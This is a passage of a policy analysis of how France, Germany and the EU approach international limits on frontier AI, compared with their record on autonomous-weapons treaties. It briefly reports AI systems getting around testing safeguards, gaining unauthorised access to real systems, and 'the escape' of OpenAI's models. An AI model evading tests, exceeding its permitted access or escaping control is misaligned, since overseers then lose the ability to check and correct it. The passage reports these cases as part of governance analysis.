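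Sixteen companies, including Mistral, made a more specific promise in Seoul. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This was a conditional halt, the fifth kind of limit, but it was voluntary and each company set its own threshold. The governments made no equivalent commitment, such as accepting a duty to stop a company that broke its word.

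France then renamed the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", which RUSI calls an unexpected turn. The leaders' statement of February 2025, on inclusive and sustainable AI, dealt with access to the technology, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the commitments companies had made there, but it did not set the thresholds ministers had discussed. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private.

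About 60 countries signed the text, including Germany, China and India, as did the European Commission. The United States and Britain did not. The British government said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

France probably dropped safety partly because it wanted to attract investment and protect Mistral, which would match its behaviour over the AI Act in 2023. The broader agenda probably also brought in countries that cared more about access than about catastrophic risks, but that doesn't explain why France could not have kept the work on thresholds alongside the rest. The text France chose to produce as host placed weaker demands on frontier developers than the one it had signed in Seoul nine months earlier.

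### Military AI

The convention and the AI Act exclude defence, so Europe's commitments on military AI consist of declarations. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States proposed in February 2023. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, including France and Germany.

The governments that endorse the declaration say they will review new systems for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems for their intended purpose, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Nobody checks whether they do. France and Germany had proposed very similar measures for autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2021 and 2022, so the declaration went no further than their own proposals. The American draft originally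 said that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this before other states joined.

The other series of declarations came from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started:

| Summit | Outcome | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
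| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands were among the 35 countries that endorsed the principles in A Coruña. The principles affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Governments are to share information about their national oversight where national security allows.

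The fall in support reflects a change in the American position more than in the European one. The main European governments kept endorsing these texts after the United States stopped, as they had kept voting for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Neither constrained them much, because the principles are voluntary and each army decides how to apply them.

France also launched a declaration during the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, about two dozen governments said they would not leave life-and-death decisions to weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That wording comes from the seven-state working paper of 2022.

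### Two calls for control in 2026

Macron sounded much keener on regulation by June 2026. He called for stronger international rules at the close of the G7 summit in Évian, according to *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026), a report from the German agency dpa published by Ghana News Agency. The American government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. SecurityWeek reports that Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised such models could be dangerous, but criticised their response as nationalist. He wanted the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together.

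Macron may have wanted this because the American restrictions made him more worried about the models, or because he worried that Washington would decide alone who could use them. He expressed both concerns in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said countries should be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part in it.

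The day before that speech, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement by leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

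Mandatory testing is the second kind of limit. The capability thresholds are more interesting because governments could attach almost any consequence to them, including a halt, though in this text the consequence is a meeting.

Friedrich Merz signed for Germany and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, along with the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Macron did not sign, and Britain and Japan were also absent. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible but said that not signing is different from opposing the principle. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister responsible for AI, had not commented.

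France probably had no great objection to the text. It had been pushing to make AI a priority at the UN that month, according to Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026). Seven weeks later, France's own declaration cited the September call approvingly as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

That declaration was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November. Companies signed it alongside governments, and it has three parts:

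1. Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which might hold testing tools and the results of stress tests.
2. The signatories will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut a model down.
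3. They will share information about serious incidents and warning signs. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The promise to comply with national standards repeats existing law in the EU, where the AI Act sets those standards, and requires nothing in a country whose authorities have set none.

The shutdown clause goes further by covering models during training and internal use, a gap in the AI Act that the escape of OpenAI's models had exposed in July. But it only requires that a developer be able to stop a model, without specifying when the developer should do so.

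The Paris Call also sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It is vaguer about institutions than the September call, mentioning only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

Accounts differ on who signed. Stanciuc lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

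Neither list includes Germany or the EU, although one of the companies, Black Forest Labs, is German. Merz and von der Leyen had signed a text in September that was in some ways more ambitious, so they probably did not think the Paris Call too strict. They may have disliked something else in it, or seen no need for a second declaration. Neither list includes a reason, and their absence is no better evidence of opposition than France's absence from the September text was.

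| Text | Legal force | What it asks for | France | Germany | EU or Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding once in force | Transparency, remedies and risk management | Through the EU | Through the EU | Ratified |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | None | Work on risk frameworks and thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | None | General aims, with no specific limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
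| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | None | Legal reviews, testing and oversight of a state's own forces | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | None | Human responsibility, testing and training | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Mandatory testing; exploring an international institution | Not at launch | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Evaluation, incident sharing and the ability to shut models down | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

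The weapons talks left open whether Germany was mostly following France, and the last two rows bear on that question. On autonomous weapons, the two governments nearly always signed the same papers. On frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, Germany signed a call that France had not signed, and then did not sign a declaration France had organised. Germany can evidently take its own position on AI, at least when the text is voluntary. A treaty would be a harder test, because a disagreement with Paris would matter more.

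### Red lines, a pause and the UN's deadline

Campaigners have asked for much more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people and a number of organisations launched in September 2025, warns that meaningful human control over AI may become increasingly difficult. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. CeSIA was one of the groups behind it. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute had asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

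None of the seven texts in the table adopts any of these proposals. The Call for Control comes closest, because its capability thresholds would at least set a point at which governments had to talk. The EU's nearest equivalent to red lines is the AI Act's list of banned uses.

Leaving a proposal out of a declaration is different from rejecting it. Donald Trump was clearly rejecting international control in September, when he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. Macron's remark about joining the frontier race is weaker evidence of rejection. A government that means to compete has a reason to oppose a pause, particularly one that would keep its own companies behind the American and Chinese leaders. But Macron was not answering a proposal for a pause, and he might accept one that stopped the leading companies and let Mistral catch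 up.

Von der Leyen has gone furthest in accepting the campaigners' description of the danger. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, she repeated a warning by leading AI researchers that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. She then proposed a panel of experts to advise governments, modelled on the one for climate change. Despite taking the risk seriously, the Commission has not so far proposed a drastic international limit on AI.

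UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most recent request on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

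The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. In the same speech, he renewed his appeal for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after Russia had removed the word "negotiate" from the mandate in Geneva. He asked for a framework for frontier AI but, as reported, left its legal form open, so a government could accept his timetable and still want only voluntary standards.

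Guterres's request is too recent to treat the lack of prominent replies from European governments as a refusal or a deliberate silence. Their earlier commitments are more informative. Merz and von der Leyen had already agreed in September to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, which covers much of what Guterres wanted. France had committed in the Paris Call to a common framework for evaluation. None of them had accepted a deadline for the work or said that the result should be binding.

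## How far does the weapons record carry over to frontier AI?

France and Germany spent years avoiding a commitment to a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that record is limited evidence that they would avoid one on frontier AI. The inference rests on two assumptions, both weaker than they seem. The first is that their conduct shows whether they would accept a binding rule on weapons. The second is that a government that accepts binding rules on weapons is more likely than others to accept them on AI.

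### What one act is worth

An act is good evidence of a government's intentions only if governments with different intentions would rarely do the same thing. An example with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Imagine 1,000 governments in the position of France and Germany in 2017. Half are willing to accept a binding rule on autonomous weapons and half are not. Suppose 90 per cent of the unwilling governments propose a declaration, because it makes them look constructive without giving up much. Suppose 60 per cent of the willing ones also propose one, as a first step. Some years later, 30 per cent of the unwilling governments and 80 per cent of the willing ones join a call to negotiate.

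| What the government has done | Unwilling | Willing | Chance that it is unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Proposed a declaration | 450 | 300 | 450 / 750 = 60% |
| Proposed a declaration, then joined the call | 135 | 240 | 135 / 375 = 36% |

Proposing the declaration moves the estimate only ten points, because many willing governments would also have proposed one. Joining the call moves it 24 points in the other direction.

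The second result depends heavily on the assumption that 30 per cent of unwilling governments would join the call for negotiations. A government that expects Russia to block negotiations can join without much risk. If this led 60 per cent of unwilling governments to join, the last row would contain 270 of them instead of 135, and the chance of unwillingness would be 270 / 510, or 53 per cent. If they joined as often as willing governments do, joining would not be evidence either way, and the estimate would stay at 60 per cent. Britain's refusal to sign in 2025 suggests that reluctant governments don't all sign, but nobody knows the true rate.

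The weapons record loses more of its predictive value in the step from weapons to AI. The more favourable result was a 64 per cent chance that the government would accept a binding rule on weapons. If 70 per cent of governments that would accept such a rule would also accept a particular limit on frontier AI, compared with 30 per cent of the others, the chance that this government accepts the AI limit is 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.3, or about 56 per cent. Without any knowledge of its weapons policy, the forecast would have been 50 per cent, so eight years of diplomacy have moved it by six points.

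The link between governments' positions on autonomous weapons and their positions on AI limits also depends on the limit. It is probably close to zero for reporting duties, which EU governments have already accepted whatever they think about drones. It should be stronger for limits on a country's own capabilities.

### Borrowing lessons from other weapons

Scholars have argued about comparisons like this for years, mostly to work out how a treaty could succeed rather than to predict what one government will do. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) divides the question into desirability and feasibility. A country finds a limit desirable if the weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. Feasibility depends partly on how clearly countries can define what they are agreeing to.

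Autonomous weapons do badly on the second test, and arms-control scholars noticed early that the older campaigns were a poor model for them. Anyone can recognise a landmine, and a doctor can photograph the injuries it causes. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one, and it leaves the same wounds. The legal argument is also weaker. Campaigners said machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, but better software might one day be able to.

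Some of these scholars therefore advised campaigners to seek a duty to keep humans in control, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer explains why even that duty is hard to write into law through the CCW, though he thinks it can be done.

If landmines are a poor guide to autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons could easily be a poor guide to AI models. Frontier AI is closer to the older weapons in one respect, because a regulator can at least define a category of models by the computing power used to train them. It is further from them in another, because the worst harms people fear from it haven't happened and there are no victims to photograph.

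The 1995 talks on blinding lasers offer a small clue about what France and Germany prefer. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only lasers designed to blind. The narrower rule was adopted. A rule about conduct suits a government that wants to keep the technology. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the EU and other jurisdictions outside the United States and China, found that prohibitions there apply to what people do with a system nearly four times as often as to what a system can do. European governments will probably find it easier to ban a use of AI than a capability.

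Nuclear weapons are the other popular comparison. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that several nuclear treaties have collapsed just as people have returned to them for ideas about AI. Some analysts welcome the comparison, while others think it distracts from what is new about AI. Those who apply it to military AI find some hope in the fact that norms slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and expert networks helped governments agree. They also warn that complex systems can have accidents even when everyone follows the rules.

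### Whose companies, and at whose cost?

A weapons treaty would restrict the French and German armed forces and their suppliers, while a treaty on frontier AI would, for now, mostly restrict American and Chinese companies. Schwab and colleagues count France among the countries without a frontier developer, though as a borderline case, because outside estimates put Mistral's models below 10^26 training operations.

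This makes acceptance more likely, since it is easier to restrict somebody else's industry. But the effect can't be very strong, because other countries without a frontier developer have done much less. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they covered legally obliges a developer to have its model evaluated. Something else must explain the AI Act, such as the size of the EU's market or the way the EU makes law.

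It is also unclear how much European rules change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. If the first argument is right, the EU's rules would be cheaper for everyone and so easier for European governments to accept, but they would do less to change the models.

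How much Europe would give up by accepting limits on frontier AI depends on what it hopes to get from the technology. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that middle powers can compete by adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. A country with that strategy loses little if American developers have to test their models before release, but a lot if they stop making better ones.

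Leicht has also argued for a much more expensive strategy, suggesting in an interview with Reed that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. A halt or a low cap on training compute would rule this out. France has more to lose than Germany, because Macron has said that France intends to take part in the race. Leicht opposes a pause, which a headline in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, called "bad policy and worse politics".

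The light burden of testing and reporting duties therefore makes states more likely to accept them, while the heavier burden of caps and halts makes acceptance less likely, particularly for France.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives countries a reason to resist limits on frontier AI that they didn't have in the weapons talks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that middle powers are less willing to accept strict rules because they worry about losing access to frontier technology. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the worry was reasonable. But the restrictions could also increase support for international rules, because a government that can't rely on Washington has a reason to want them, as Macron concluded within days.

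### Checking compliance, and exempting armies

A cap on training compute is technically easier to verify than most rules on autonomous weapons. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre with thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. Outsiders can't normally inspect a drone's software, and its owner can change it after an inspection.

This should make heavy limits on AI more acceptable to France and Germany than the weapons talks suggest. Both countries accepted deep cuts in their conventional forces, and inspections of their chemical plants, under treaties that bound their rivals and allowed for verification. The light duties don't need any such change, because the EU's AI Office can already check compliance.

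Politics may cancel the technical advantage. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or to its training processes. Without that access, inspectors might be able to count chips but not establish what the chips were being used for.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes enforcement proposals under which each member would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their work by withholding it. France insists on national control of its defence, so it would presumably dislike letting the United States or China shut down French data centres. If an agreement has no such keys, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that reputation can matter little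 to a government that feels threatened.

Armies want autonomous weapons for fighting. Frontier models also have military uses, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers, but most of their users are civilians. Lawmakers can therefore exempt defence from a reporting or testing duty, as they did in the AI Act, and governments can accept the duty without restricting their armed forces.

A military exemption would defeat the purpose of the heavier limits, such as a cap or a halt. If a halt left out military projects, a defence ministry could hire a company to train the model that the halt was supposed to prevent. A serious cap or halt therefore also has to cover armies and intelligence services. This makes France and Germany's conduct on weapons more relevant to these limits than to lighter ones, and makes both countries less likely to agree to them.

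### Who decides, and who else joins?

The CCW gives each government a veto, but the EU mostly decides on AI models by qualified majority. The Council usually approves international agreements the same way, unless they concern a field such as defence, where it must be unanimous. France therefore probably could not stop the EU from joining a treaty that only required civilian developers to test their models, particularly if Germany supported it.

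A dispute in 2026 shows that the EU can act when France is reluctant. Pax Silica is an American-led arrangement for securing supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* reports that France at first opposed taking part, but the EU joined in late June. France wasn't necessarily outvoted, and may have got something in return.

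Majority voting raises the forecast for the EU's acceptance of light and moderate limits well above what the CCW record would suggest. It raises the forecast for a halt much less, because governments would treat a halt as a matter of national security and each would expect to decide for itself.

The United States and China matter more for AI than for most of the weapons that Europeans have given up. When France destroyed its landmines, its own soldiers stopped using them regardless of what Russia did. If Europe alone stopped training large models, the world's most capable models would keep improving at the same speed. A European halt without the two leaders would be expensive and achieve almost nothing, so refusing one would be weak evidence of French or German attitudes to limits in general.

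Neither of the leading AI countries seems ready to join a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wants to. This sharply lowers the forecast for accepting caps and halts, but barely changes it for duties that the EU already imposes without those countries.

Among proposals for the heaviest limits, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council, though other important states might join the council later. France and Germany might still join the agreement, even though others had written its terms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, suggests that an agreement between the leading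 states would give others a powerful incentive to sign. It also describes schemes that would share the benefits of AI with members or restrict trade in AI products with countries that stay out. Such schemes would put Europe at a disadvantage if it refused, which no arms treaty has done to France or Germany.

Some advocates of a halt would start with the middle powers rather than the two leading AI states, then use trade restrictions to bring those two in. The weapons record is discouraging for that plan. France and Germany did not sponsor the seven-state proposal for a protocol in October 2026, even though doing so would have required much less of them than a trade war with Washington would.

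### Forecasts for the five kinds of limit

Three explanations of European behavior remain consistent with the record on arms treaties: Europeans accept limits when they give up little, they may agree to give up more when their rivals do the same and compliance can be checked, and they keep useful weapons when they are in danger. The next table applies these explanations to a binding international agreement on frontier AI that the United States and China have not joined.

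| Kind of limit | If cost decides | If rivals and verification matter | If threat decides | Do the explanations agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Accept | Accept, since the duty is cheap | Accept, with defence exempt | Yes |
| Evaluation and risk management | Accept | Accept, since EU law already requires it | Accept, with defence exempt | Yes |
| Prohibited uses or capabilities | Accept bans on things that Europeans don't want | Refuse bans that cost more | Refuse bans on anything useful in war | Partly |
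| Licensing or compute caps | Accept a cap well above European models; refuse a low one | Refuse a low cap | Refuse if Europe needs its own models for defence | No |
| A halt | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on which danger seems greater | No |

France's current position and its plans point to the most different conclusions on compute caps. A cap at 10^26 operations would stop the leading American developers without affecting Mistral's existing models, so on today's figures France would lose almost nothing. But the same cap could severely restrict what France plans to build. France dealt with a similar problem over autonomous weapons by proposing to ban a category that excluded the systems it wanted. If it ever supports a compute cap, it will probably want one that leaves European developers plenty of room to grow.

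A sense of threat could make European leaders either more or less willing to accept a halt. Fear of Russia makes advanced AI more valuable to European armies, as it made landmines more valuable to Finland, but fear of the AI itself makes a halt more attractive. Landmines raised no comparable fear of losing control of the weapon. Von der Leyen has described the danger from AI in very strong terms, so if European leaders came to believe it was close, they might go further toward a halt than the arms cases would lead us to expect.

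The following forecasts for roughly the next five years combine these predictions with what the three have done on AI. They are judgements about what each would do if such an agreement were open to it, not about whether anyone will write one. "Likely" means a chance of at least two in three, "unlikely" at most one in three and "very unlikely" at most one in ten. Where a cell has two entries, the first assumes that the United States and China stay out and the second that both join and accept verification.

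| Kind of limit | France | Germany | EU as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Evaluation and risk management | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Prohibited uses | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Prohibited capabilities | Unlikely / about even | About even / likely | About even / likely |
| Licensing or compute caps | Unlikely / about even | Unlikely / likely | Unlikely / about even |
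| A halt | Very unlikely / unlikely | Very unlikely / about even | Very unlikely / unlikely |

The first three rows rest mainly on the AI Act and would be much the same if France and Germany had never discussed autonomous weapons. The weapons record matters more in the later rows, where it is part of the reason to expect the two governments to refuse heavy limits that their rivals reject but still take part in the talks.

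France and Germany differ in the last three rows because France has more of a frontier industry to protect and guards its military independence more closely. Of the two, only Germany signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. But the difference is small, and it is a guess. Germany has tended to stay close to France on weapons and could do so again once a treaty was at stake, and in 2023 it defended its own AI developers as firmly as France did.

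The forecast for the EU as a whole matches Germany's on capabilities, because a majority could probably agree on a ban for civilian models without France. But governments would insist on unanimity for a halt, and several would have doubts, so on that question the forecast matches France's.

All of this assumes that no AI crisis happens first. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid agreement may become possible only after one, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over a system, and they point to the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A crisis would change the last three rows of the table most, but the direction is uncertain. If it began with another country's military AI, it could persuade Europeans that they needed their own.

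### Should the weapons record count at all?

A sceptic could reasonably ignore the weapons record because diplomats and defence officials made policy on autonomous weapons, while digital and economy ministers led on AI models. There is little reason to think that Germany's disarmament delegation in Geneva influenced the German government's resistance to the AI Act's rules on models.

The leaders are changing too. Germany has had three chancellors since 2017. Macron has been France's president throughout, but he can't stand again in 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether France joins any treaty on frontier AI.

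The documents also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The working paper that France and Germany joined in November 2025 only repeated the September call to negotiate. In the earlier illustration, counting the paper as a separate act would lower the chance of unwillingness from 36 to 17 per cent, and counting a third signing of the same request would lower it to 7 per cent. France and Germany would then look almost certain to accept a binding rule only because they had repeated themselves.

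Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists France and Germany among 50 states that on 22 October 2026 called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back the call. The summary doesn't clearly distinguish this call from the seven-state proposal for a draft protocol. If France and Germany were endorsing a protocol, their support is new evidence and considerably stronger than their earlier signatures, but it adds very little if they were only asking for negotiations again.

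The easiest objection to answer is that governments have changed. Under Angela Merkel, Olaf Scholz and Friedrich Merz, Germany supported texts that left their legal form open and kept the talks inside the CCW. This consistency probably reflects something more durable than the chancellors' personal views, such as Germany's alliances or the interests of its armed forces, which the next chancellor will inherit.

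The fact that separate ministries handle weapons and AI matters less for the strictest limits than for the mildest. A digital minister can negotiate a testing rule, but a cap or halt that covered military projects would involve the defence ministry, and the head of government would have to settle any dispute. Officials in the two fields have also raised similar objections, calling a weapons ban premature and rules for AI models untested.

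For the lighter limits, the sceptic is right that better evidence exists and should come first. But the AI Act shows what France and Germany accept when most of the burden falls on foreign companies and a majority might outvote them. A compute cap or a halt would restrict their own ambitions, and they would probably be free to refuse it. The weapons talks and the older arms treaties are the best available evidence of how they behave in that position, even if the dispute over autonomous weapons is only one case. None of those cases can show how Europeans would treat a limit on a technology they buy mainly from the countries they would be asking to stop.
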